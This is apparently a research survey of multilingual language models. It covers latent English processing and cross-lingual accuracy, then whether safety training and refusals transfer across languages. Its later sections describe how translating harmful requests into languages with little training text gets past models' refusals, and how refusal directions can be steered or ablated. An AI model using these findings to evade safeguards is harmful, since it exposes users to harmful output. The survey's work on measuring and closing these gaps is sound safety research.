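*OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) compared different training texts for continued pretraining, keeping the architecture, tokenizer and training settings the same. It extended OLMo 2, whose training text is public and almost all English, to ten Asian languages, including Chinese. For the new text, one recipe used ordinary text in each language, and another used only parallel data, meaning English sentences paired with their translations. In every recipe, a quarter of the text was English from OLMo 2's original training, which keeps the model from forgetting what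 it had learned.

The logit lens showed an English phase on Chinese gap-filling prompts with both recipes, but English was generally less probable in the model trained on ordinary text. So the mix does affect the strength of the phase when everything else is equal. It is less clear which feature of the mix is responsible, because the recipes differed in two ways. For the 7B model, about half of all tokens were English in the parallel recipe, compared with roughly a quarter in the other. The parallel text also directly taught the model to link each foreign sentence to an English one. A third recipe with as much English as the parallel one but no translation pairs would show which difference mattered.

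*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* trained models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The English share of the training text ranged from 90% to 20% across the models, and the other four languages split the rest equally. All the models used a tokenizer built from equal amounts of the five languages. The larger models had 12 layers and 178 million parameters.

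The researchers broke each model's feed-forward computation into features and gave every feature a score for how evenly it responded to the five languages:

H(f) = −Σ p(ℓ) log p(ℓ) / log 5

Here p(ℓ) is the share of the feature's activity that falls on language ℓ. A feature that responds to one language scores 0, one that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. In every mix, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again at the end. The researchers then trained a model on equal parts of only French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and found the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6.

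A shared middle space therefore doesn't require English, or any dominant language. This narrows the possible causes of the English phase, because sharing seems to come with multilingual training in general, and the mix of languages affects where the shared space lies. But the score doesn't measure whether that space is closer to one language. If a model translated everything into English, its English features would respond to all five languages and score 1.

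Even the models trained on equal amounts of each language did best in English. The researchers attribute this to the tokenizer, which split Arabic words into small pieces despite also being trained on equal amounts of each language. As a result, they say, the layers up to layer 3 had to use their capacity to reassemble words. On a few prompts, the model trained on 90% English lacked the late cluster of English features that one would expect if it always used English as an intermediate language.

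The pattern may depend on scale. It was absent in models with four layers and present in the 1B version of Llama 3.2, so it may take a different form in models a thousand times larger than those the researchers trained. The researchers also didn't systematically test how much results vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

*Double Trouble* (2026) compared 310-million-parameter models trained on English alone with others trained on English and a second language, and found that the second language changed how the models represented English concepts. The researchers measured where held-out English words fell along 50 fixed contrasts in meaning. The words' positions in the bilingual models were shifted from those in the English-only models, by more than they differed between English-only runs with different random starts. The shift was largest on average in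 the middle layers, and its direction depended on the second language.

If the middle layers of a model trained on English and Japanese hold different meanings from those of an English-only model, calling them an "English" pivot is inexact, even where the logit lens returns English words. The evidence comes from one run per bilingual condition, and the researchers didn't test whether the shift changed the models' output.

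The largest controlled set of models comes from *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche et al., 2025). The models have 1.1 or 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 languages with one tokenizer, with the English share ranging from 0 to 100%. In one series, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in other languages. In the other, the non-English text stayed at 90 billion tokens and English was added to it, up to a total of 225 billion.

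When the total amount of training text was fixed, the models' predictions in other languages stayed about as good until English made up roughly 40% of it, then got worse. When the amount of non-English text was fixed instead, the predictions hardly changed even when English reached 60%. The decline in the first case came from having less text in the other languages, not from the presence of English.

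One model was trained only on English for the first quarter of training and then on all the languages, a setup that resembles continued pretraining. It ended up about as good in the other languages as a model trained on all the languages from the start.

Foroutan and colleagues measured prediction quality and benchmark scores but not hidden states, so good results in Polish or Thai don't show whether a model reached them through English. But their two series separate the share of English from its amount, and their staged training separates the order of the languages from the mix, two factors that are confounded in released models like Swallow and LLM-jp. Running the logit lens on Foroutan and colleagues' models with French-to-Chinese prompts would show whether the English phase depends on the share of English, its amount, or the order of the languages.

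## Effects on accuracy and consistency across languages

A model whose middle layers lean towards English might answer worse in other languages because it has an extra step to get wrong, or better because it learned most of what it knows from English text. An accuracy score alone can't settle this, since it counts three different failures as the same. Suppose a user asks for the Uzbek translation of Spanish "lento" ("slow"), which is "sekin". The model may get the concept wrong and write the Uzbek word for "long", get the concept right but write a wrong Uzbek word, or answer in the wrong language with "slow".

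### The translation barrier

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, propose that a model first works out an answer in a form that depends little on the output language, then translates it in the last few layers. They attribute many poor answers in languages with little training text to the translation step.

One study tested how well the instruction-tuned 8B versions of Aya 23 and Llama 3.1 translated 400 words, split equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. The researchers decoded the last ten layers with the logit lens and compared each output with lists of accepted translations from Google Translate. They counted the output of a layer before the final one as correct if it was an accepted word in any language except the source. For example, when a model was translating Spanish "lento" ("slow")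 into Uzbek, a late layer produced the Vietnamese word "chậm", which has the same meaning.

For each source word x, the translation loss is

TL(x) = maxⱼ M′(layer j) − M(final layer)

M′ is 1 if layer j has the right concept in this sense, and the maximum runs over the layers before the last. M is 1 only if the final output is an accepted word in the target language. The translation loss proportion is the sum of TL(x) divided by the number of words with a wrong final output. If a model fails on 300 of the 400 words and an earlier layer had the right concept for 210 of those 300, the proportion is 70%. The other 30% count as failures to find the concept.

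| Source language | Aya 23, right concept before the last layer | Aya 23, translation loss proportion | Llama 3.1, translation loss proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

These are averages over the target languages. Translation loss accounts for more than half of the failures in 65% of the language pairs in Aya 23 and 78% in Llama 3.1. Its share is highest for Spanish to Catalan in Aya 23 (82.3%) and Spanish to Marathi in Llama 3.1 (91.1%). But Aya 23 does badly when translating from Telugu because it usually doesn't understand the source word, so it rarely has the right concept to translate. A weak source language therefore tends to cause the first type of failure, while a weak target language tends to cause one of the other two.

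The size of the barrier depends partly on the word lists, which contain 12.9 accepted words per concept in Russian but only 2.3 in Marathi and 1.4 in Catalan. For a Spanish source word, any of nine earlier layers can match any of about 200 words across 35 languages, while the final output can match only one or two Catalan words. A correct Catalan synonym missing from the list would count as a translation failure, which inflates the proportion most for the languages with the largest reported barrier.

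The proportion also doesn't distinguish wrong words from answers in the wrong language, but the layer-by-layer results help to separate them for Marathi. As the model moves away from other languages in the last layers, correct outputs disappear in every language, so the model doesn't usually end up with the right word in English. It seems to lose the word while changing languages.

English accounted for 30.7% of the correct words in Aya 23's earlier layers and 48.5% in Llama 3.1's. Most of the rest were in other languages with a lot of training text. The instructions were always in English, which may have raised its share. The mix of languages was similar for every target language, which fits the idea of a shared first step, but the target affected how often the model found the right concept. In Aya 23, the right concept appeared 32.9 percentage points less often in translation from Spanish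 into Amharic than from Spanish into English.

In a small test on four language pairs, the 70B version of Llama 3.1 found the concept about as often as the 8B version but translated it into the target language more often. Translation failures still made up a large share of its errors.

This evidence is correlational, since the researchers decoded hidden states but didn't change them. Patching could test the proposal. If a researcher copied an averaged concept representation, like those Dumas and colleagues used, into a prompt asking for Marathi and the model still failed, the failure would come from the later layers.

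### The same question in several languages

Multiple-choice tests avoid the wording problem because the model answers with a letter. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* used this format to test whether a model that answers a question correctly in one language also does so in another. It evaluated three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on reading comprehension in 122 languages (Belebele), exam questions in 15 (mMMLU) and common-sense questions in 10 (mHellaSwag). The researchers compared only the probabilities of the letters, which also ruled out answers in the wrong language.

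Their first measure, consistency, is the rank correlation between a model's orderings of the answer choices in two languages. It rewards agreement whether or not the answers are right. The two transfer measures separate these cases:

positive transfer from A to B = (questions right in both) / (questions right in A)

negative transfer from A to B = (questions with the same wrong answer in both) / (questions wrong in A)

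Suppose a model gets 60 questions right in English and 40 in Swahili, 36 of them in both. Positive transfer is 0.6 from English to Swahili and 0.9 in the other direction. These are the averages over all language pairs for Qwen 2.5 3B:

| Test | Accuracy | Consistency | Positive transfer | Negative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 51.7% | 0.276 | 0.599 | 0.278 |
| mMMLU | 47.8% | 0.423 | 0.662 | 0.440 |
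| mHellaSwag | 52.9% | 0.418 | 0.663 | 0.385 |

If answering correctly in one language did not change the chance of answering correctly in another, average positive transfer would equal average accuracy. On Belebele, average positive transfer is 0.599, only a little above the average accuracy of 0.517. Part of that gap must come from easy questions, which a model can get right in both languages even if it learned the answers separately. The measure alone therefore does not show that knowledge transfers between languages.

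Larger models were more accurate, but their consistency and transfer across languages improved little. Transfer was higher between related languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, and between languages with the same script. Indonesian, for instance, shared more correct answers with European languages than with Chinese, Korean or Japanese. There was little transfer from other languages to Yoruba, even in the larger models.

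To connect this with the intermediate language, the researchers used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the answer choices written out in the prompt's language and in English:

log [ p(choices in the prompt's language) / p(choices in English) ]

English was ahead in the middle layers of the smaller models, but in the larger ones the prompt's language took over well before the final layer, at layer 22 in Gemma 2 27B and layer 40 in Qwen 2.5 32B. Schut and colleagues found a strong English phase in Gemma 2 27B, but the two results may not conflict. Their counting rule was lenient, and the prompt in the multiple-choice test contains the answer choices in the native language but not in English, so the model could be preparing to copy them.

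A language's average ratio tended to be higher where its answers agreed less with those in other languages. The table gives the correlation between the ratio and consistency in Qwen 2.5:

| Model | Belebele | mMMLU | mHellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 7B | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 32B | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

The researchers conclude that working outside the English-like shared space reduces transfer, but the correlation could have other causes. The amount of training text in a language could affect both the ratio and the answers. The correlations are strongest on the test with the fewest languages, which also used automatic translations.

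The causal evidence comes from a steering experiment. For each language, the researchers took 50 questions with their English versions and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the last token:

v = average of [ h(English question) − h(same question in the other language) ]

They then added γ · v to the hidden state while the model answered other questions. In Gemma 2 2B, steering towards English made the model more accurate and more consistent with its English answers. Accuracy was highest with γ between 2 and 3, and steering away from English lowered it. The vector was an average over different questions, so it couldn't have supplied the answers. Some errors must therefore come from how the model processes the question in another language, not from missing knowledge. These are errors of the first kind, since the output is a letter either way.

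The benefit was largest for Latin-script languages in which the model had performed poorly, and smaller for exam questions and larger models. On two of the tests, steering Qwen 2.5 32B towards English could make its answers more consistent with its English answers but less accurate, since consistency can rise when a model repeats the mistakes it makes in English.

The experiment doesn't show that English is the only useful direction, since a vector towards Spanish might have helped Catalan as much. Like the earlier steering results, the experiment can't show that the unsteered model reasons in English. The researchers warn against using such methods beyond reasoning tasks, because they might reinforce cultural biases like those in the questions about "our country".

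### Disturbing the latent language

If a consistent intermediate language helps a model, disturbing it should lower accuracy. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (Ozaki et al., 2025) tested this on LLM-jp-3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The researchers used GPT-4o to write gap-filling questions with single-token answers, 2,000 for each language or translation direction. Some questions asked for translations and others for facts about countries and cultures. Before each question, they put text in English, Japanese or Chinese about the history and culture of a region, followed by an instruction to act like someone from that region. This text filled between 20% and 100% of the model's maximum input, which is 32,768 tokens for Qwen 2.5.

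They decoded the second half of the layers with the logit lens and labelled the tokens with a language classifier. For each candidate language v, they then computed

score(v) = Σ wⱼ · KL(j, j+1) / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = P(j, v) + P(j+1, v)

P(j, v) is the probability of language v at layer j. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the decoded probabilities change from one layer to the next, and is 0 if they don't change. Both sums include only the steps where the most likely language at layer j+1 is not v. Suppose Japanese is the most likely language at layers 21 and 22, while the probability of English falls from 0.6 at layer 20 to 0.4 at layer 21 and 0.2 at layer 22. If the divergences for these two steps are 0.3 and 0.1, the English score is (1.0 · 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.1) / 1.6 ≈ 0.23. The model's overall score is the lowest of the three languages' scores, and a lower score means a steadier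 latent language.

The score is undefined in the steadiest case, when English ranks first at every layer, because no step counts towards the English score and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. The divergence also rises when a model switches from one Japanese word to another, even though the language stays the same.

The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between the score and accuracy. These are some of the results on the culture questions, with the values at 20% and 100% added text:

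| Model | Question | Added text | Score | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 | English | English | 0.10 → 0.13 | 22% → 17% | −0.97 |
| LLM-jp-3 | Japanese | English | 0.09 → 0.11 | 13% → 4% | −0.83 |
| LLM-jp-3 | English | Chinese | 0.04 → 0.13 | 10% → 12% | −0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 | English | Chinese | 0.09 → 0.09 | 32% → 28% | −0.87 |
| Gemma 3 | English | English | 0.02 → 0.02 | 29% → 12% | 0.98 |

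LLM-jp-3 mostly follows the prediction, but Gemma 3 goes the opposite way. Gemma 3's score hardly changes while its accuracy more than halves, so the correlation of 0.98 rests on tiny differences in score. Each correlation also comes from only five points, so anything between about −0.88 and 0.88 could easily be chance. The third row is the most useful because accuracy didn't fall even though the latent language became much less steady.

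In translation with LLM-jp-3, the correlations ranged from −1.0 to 0.29 depending on the direction and the added text. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't always need a consistent latent language to do well, and suggest that it can adapt to the output language near the last layers.

The added text caused the changes in accuracy, since the researchers controlled it, but consistency and accuracy were only shown to be correlated. A very long, irrelevant prompt could lower a model's accuracy and make its middle layers less consistent without either effect causing the other.

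The study also can't separate the three failures. Qwen 2.5 answered about 0% of the Japanese questions and at most 1% of the Chinese ones correctly, which is implausibly low for a model that solves mathematics problems in Chinese. It may have known the answers but written them in English or in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

### Reasoning models in 11 languages

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering, which gives them more chances to work in a language other than the one they are writing in. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models that DeepSeek based on Qwen 2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The main test, MGSM, has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The researchers made each model reason in the language of the problem, cut the reasoning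 off at different points and asked for the answer immediately. The answer is a number, so wording and output language have almost no effect on the final step.

For each share r of the reasoning that they kept, they measured accuracy a(r) and the proportion g(r) of right answers where the number already appeared in the visible text. They combined these in a latent reasoning score:

LRS = ∫ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

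A high score means that a model often has the right answer before writing it down. If accuracy is 0.6 at some point and a quarter of those answers are already visible, that point contributes 0.45. The table also gives the average accuracy over all the cut-off points, the integral of a(r) alone, for the 32B model:

| Language | Average accuracy | Latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 |
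| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| French | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On much harder competition problems, the latent reasoning score was close to zero in every language, reaching at most 0.06 in the 32B model. Average accuracy was 0.18 in English and 0.01 in Swahili. The language gap on MGSM also appeared in an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and in Nemotron-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek's training method doesn't explain it.

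Some of the early correct answers may come from memory. The researchers took problems that the models had solved without any written reasoning and changed one number in each. The 32B model, given ten attempts, still produced the old answer for 27 to 47% of them, depending on the language. The old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the edited problems, so the rate of memorised answers is probably lower. When the researchers reworded the problems without changing their meaning, the model still solved 76 to 91% of them.

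Liu and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct number through the layers. Within each model, the curves were similar across languages, which shows that the answer becomes decodable at similar depths. The curves do not show which language the model computes the answer in, because the digits are the same in every language.

To look for English-like representations, one study compared the hidden state at the end of each partial reasoning text with the state for the English version of the same problem. In R1-Qwen-32B, the similarity was higher for languages with a lot of training text, including Chinese and Russian, than for Japanese or Telugu. For German, it was almost as high on problems the model got wrong as on those it got right. For Thai, it was higher on the problems the model got right. For Swahili, it was low in both cases, and the states were relatively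 closer to those of other languages.

The researchers interpret this as a reasoning path centred on English. The comparison is correlational, and the model writes separate reasoning text in each language, so two states can differ because the model had reached a different step. The German result suggests that being close to English isn't enough for a right answer. It doesn't seem necessary either, since average accuracy was almost the same in Japanese (0.63) as in French (0.64), although the Japanese states were less like the English ones.

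## Whether safety training in English carries over to other languages

If the middle layers represent meaning in a space that languages share, safety training in English should also change how a model behaves in other languages. The change should be largest in languages whose hidden states are closest to those for English.

An invented example shows how safety training in English could carry over to German but have little effect in a language the model knows poorly. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the first for concept and the second for language, and a neuron with weights (1, 0.5) pushes the output towards insults. An English insult at (3, 1) activates the neuron at 3.5, and a German one at (3, 0) activates it at 3. In the poorly known language, the same insult might lie at (1, −1) and activate the neuron at only 0.5. If training on English text cuts the neuron's output by nine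 tenths, English and German lose most of the push towards insults. The third language changes little, because the neuron contributed little to its insults and whatever else produces them is unaffected.

Safety training in English would carry over to other languages in both an English-centred space and a neutral one, so this transfer doesn't show which kind of space a model has. Training in other languages is more informative. In a neutral space, safety training in German should help English about as much as training in English helps German, while in an English-centred space, training in English might transfer better.

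### Reducing toxic text with English examples

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested the prediction on toxic text, such as insults and threats. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

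Here p is the model's current probability for a continuation, and p₀ is its probability before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one. All 24,576 training pairs were in English.

The researchers then gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, in 17 languages that included Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Indonesian. For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens, and an automatic classifier scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation (a score of 0.5 or higher), averaged over the languages.

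| Model | Parameters trained | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya 23 8B | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

The larger models improved less, but the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in them to save computation. When they trained BLOOM 1.7B the same way, it stayed more toxic than when they trained all its parameters, so at least part of the difference comes from the training method.

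Training also made the text somewhat less fluent, measured by how well another model could predict it, and made the larger models' text less varied. Some loss of fluency is expected, because a polite continuation of a toxic prompt is less natural than a toxic one. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese hardly changed.

### The neurons behind the change

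Li and colleagues looked for the cause in mGPT. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments, then searched the model's 196,608 feed-forward neurons for those whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the classifier's weight vector. Of the 100 closest, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

Some of these neurons raise the probability of related words in several languages at once. One promotes "propaganda", "corrupt", the German "Politiker" and the beginning of the Russian word for propaganda. The 36 neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many languages, and their activity fell in all 17 after the English training. When the researchers lowered the activations without any training, average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. English training therefore seems to carry over to other languages because it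 suppresses neurons that respond in several languages.

The search started from an English classifier and English prompts, so it couldn't have found a neuron that produces toxic text only in Korean. The researchers also list no toxic theme for at least 13 of the 36 neurons, some of which promote only word fragments.

To predict where the training would transfer, they measured how well mGPT aligns each language with English. They took 200 toxic prompts and their translations and checked how often the English prompt whose hidden state was most similar to a translated prompt's was the correct match. Across languages, this accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the relative fall in toxicity. The correlation was 0.59 in BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 in BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 in Llama 2.

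A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Romance and Germanic languages had the highest accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity, while toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. These four also had the least training text in mGPT, which could explain both the poor alignment and the weak transfer. Czech supports this explanation, since its transfer was weak even though it uses the Latin alphabet and is more closely related to English than Korean or Arabic is.

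### Training refusals in one language at a time

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise what the user wants and switch to a different kind of answer, as well as avoid certain words. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found little transfer of refusal between languages, even to Chinese. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites a study in which training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in languages with a lot of training text but only 20% in languages with little.

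Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran a more controlled test in 12 European languages. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had disabled refusals, so that Meta's safety training would have little effect on the comparison. They then trained these models using DPO, with refusals as the preferred answers, and tested each model on 1,400 harmful requests per language. The table gives the average share of requests that received a harmful answer.

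| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six languages with much training text | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

The researchers conclude that English-only training is insufficient. Their results support this for the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones after English training. The full set may have done better partly because it has twelve times as many examples.

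For the 8B model, the twelve-language set is the worst of the four in the paper's table, although its text describes that set as the best for both sizes. After English training alone, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests, compared with 34.6% for Meta's released version.

Part of this success may come from the model answering in the wrong language. After English-only training, the 8B model's share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model nearly always answered in the right language. An English refusal counts as safe even if the user can't read it. The 8B model may have learned to refuse in English, which would carry over more easily than refusing in Slovenian.

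Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately. The third column below averages their figures for the other eleven languages.

| Training language | Harmful answers in that language | Average in the other eleven | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% | 12.0% |
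| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% | 5.3% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% | 35.0% |

Safety training in every language transferred to the others to some extent, and even training in Latvian lowered the average for the other languages from about 60% to 22%. English transferred best, and in seven of the eleven other languages, training in English worked better than training in the language itself. Each language had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

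### The refusal direction in different languages

Training experiments show that refusals can transfer, but not what the languages share inside the model. Earlier work on English had found that much of a model's tendency to refuse lies along one direction in its hidden states. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and computed such a direction for each language ℓ:

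d(ℓ) = mean h(harmful requests in ℓ) − mean h(harmless requests in ℓ)

The directions for different languages were roughly parallel in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1, their cosine similarity was consistently high and peaked around layer 12 of 32.

The researchers distinguish a weaker hypothesis, that the English direction works in other languages, from a stronger one, that a direction from any language with reliable refusals works. Their interventions support the stronger one, since directions from German, Chinese and Thai influenced refusals in the other languages much as the English one did. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

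Wang and colleagues' method may overstate the similarity because they left out harmful requests that a model didn't tend to refuse in a given language. The directions therefore describe successful refusals and are less informative about harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

Parallel directions don't guarantee that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To measure the separation, the researchers used the silhouette score. For one request, it is

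s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from requests of its own kind and b its average distance from the other kind. If harmful requests lie 4 units from one another and 8 from the harmless ones, the score is 0.5. If the second distance is only 5.1, it is about 0.22.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Yoruba | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
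| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

English has the clearest separation between harmful and harmless requests in each model, though the languages are nearly even in Gemma 2. Wang and colleagues see weak separation as a key reason why translated requests get past refusals. But Llama 3.1 complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba and few in German, even though Yoruba had the higher separation score. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests lie close together, which raises the score even when they aren't far from the harmless ones. The score is therefore a poor guide to how often a model refuses.

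### A signal that falls short

A language could share the refusal direction but have hidden states that don't extend far enough along it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested this in the same three models with 23 languages. They took one direction from ten languages with a lot of training text and scored every request by how far its hidden state extended along that direction.

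Suppose harmful English requests score around 10 along the direction, harmless ones score around 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. If harmful Khmer requests score around 5 and harmless ones around 0, the direction still separates the two groups, but the model answers both. Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern. In most languages, including many languages where the model seldom refused, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. Harmful requests had lower scores in languages with little training text.

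If this is the problem, a few examples in the target language should help correct it. The researchers trained a small classifier on the ten languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. While the model answered, they strengthened the shared direction for requests the classifier labelled harmful and dampened it for the rest, without changing any weights. The table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

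| Model | Unchanged | Ten other languages only | With target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

For Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came without any examples in the target language, but Llama got worse until the researchers added some. Of the failures that remained in Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had caught but the model answered even with the direction strengthened, so recognising harm is not always enough to produce a refusal.

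The conclusion that these models recognise harm in nearly every language conflicts with Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their measure is the percentage of the English direction that another language retains:

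retained = 100 · (d(English) · d(ℓ)) / (d(English) · d(English))

At layer 16, the percentage retained was below 10%, and often negative, for every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama. There, 27% was retained and the cosine similarity between the English and Swahili directions was 0.46, so the Swahili direction was only about 0.6 times as long as the English one. In Qwen 2.5, Swahili retained −1%.

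Aziz and colleagues' direction separated the average harmful request from the average harmless one in Swahili in Qwen 2.5, which a direction that retained no separation couldn't do. The choice of layer can't explain the discrepancy, since they used layer 15 for Qwen. But their direction came from ten languages instead of English alone, and they used different requests, from an extended version of Wang and colleagues' dataset. That dataset takes harmful and harmless requests from separate collections, so topic and style might separate the two groups even if the model barely represented harm. Testing both directions on the same requests would show which difference matters.

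Oppong and colleagues only observed hidden states, and they acknowledge that splitting words into many tokens may have distorted those states, especially in Amharic. They also had no comparison model of this size that was explicitly safety-trained in an African language.

### Whether the bridge has to be English

The strongest case for an English bridge comes from the single-language training runs, where safety training in English transferred best to other languages. English training cut harmful answers in Latvian from 53.9% to 6.2%, while Latvian training cut those in English only from 74.7% to 35.0%. This would be expected if refusals acted on a representation closer to English. But the Llama 3.1 models also learned from far more English than Latvian text, so they may have processed the English examples better.

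Other results are hard to explain if transfer depends on English. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on the eleven other languages, the rate of harmful answers in English fell to 2.5% in the 8B model and 2.4% in the 70B one. Training also carried over between related languages. After training in Slovak, the rate was 4.6% in Czech but 17.6% in English, and after training in Portuguese, it was 2.1% in Spanish and 5.3% in English. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) found that safety vectors from Arabic and English requests each improved refusals in both languages, though by different amounts in different models.

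A shared representation seems to be enough for safety training in English to carry over to other languages, even if the logit lens doesn't decode that representation as English. The clearest evidence from the toxicity experiments comes from BLOOM. Tamo and colleagues found no English phase in the 7.1B version with the logit lens, yet English training cut its toxicity by 71%, more than in any other model that Li and colleagues trained the same way.

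Safety training doesn't necessarily carry over to other languages better in a model trained mostly on English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports that Olmo 3.1 32B, whose predecessor learned almost entirely from English text, gave harmful answers to none of 200 English requests but to 13.7% of their translations. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translations. The two models' safety training also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language mix.

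If languages share the parts of a model that produce refusals, developers may be able to strengthen those parts directly. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) does this by training selected neurons that several languages use for safety. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, copy or blend layers from a model safety-trained in English into models specialised in languages with little training text. Without further training, the combined models gave fewer harmful answers than the specialised ones and did about as well on general tests. This shows that safety learned in English can work inside a model adapted to another language, but the method requires the two models to have compatible layers.

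Repeating the twelve-language training with a model pretrained on a balanced mix of languages would help explain why English was the best source. If English lost its lead, its advantage in Llama likely came from the amount of English text in Llama's pretraining. If it kept the lead, the cause would more likely be the English examples or the way the model writes refusals.

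## Why refusals are weaker in some languages

Safety training in English carries over to other languages unevenly, so a model can refuse nearly every harmful request in English and still answer most of them in Amharic or Zulu. The gap varies widely between models and depends on how a study counts nonsensical answers.

### Early measurements on ChatGPT and GPT-4

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests from English into nine languages, then gave the requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4. They translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 classify them as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent).

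| Language | ChatGPT, harmful | ChatGPT, invalid | GPT-4, harmful | GPT-4, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Chinese | 2.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 2.9% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
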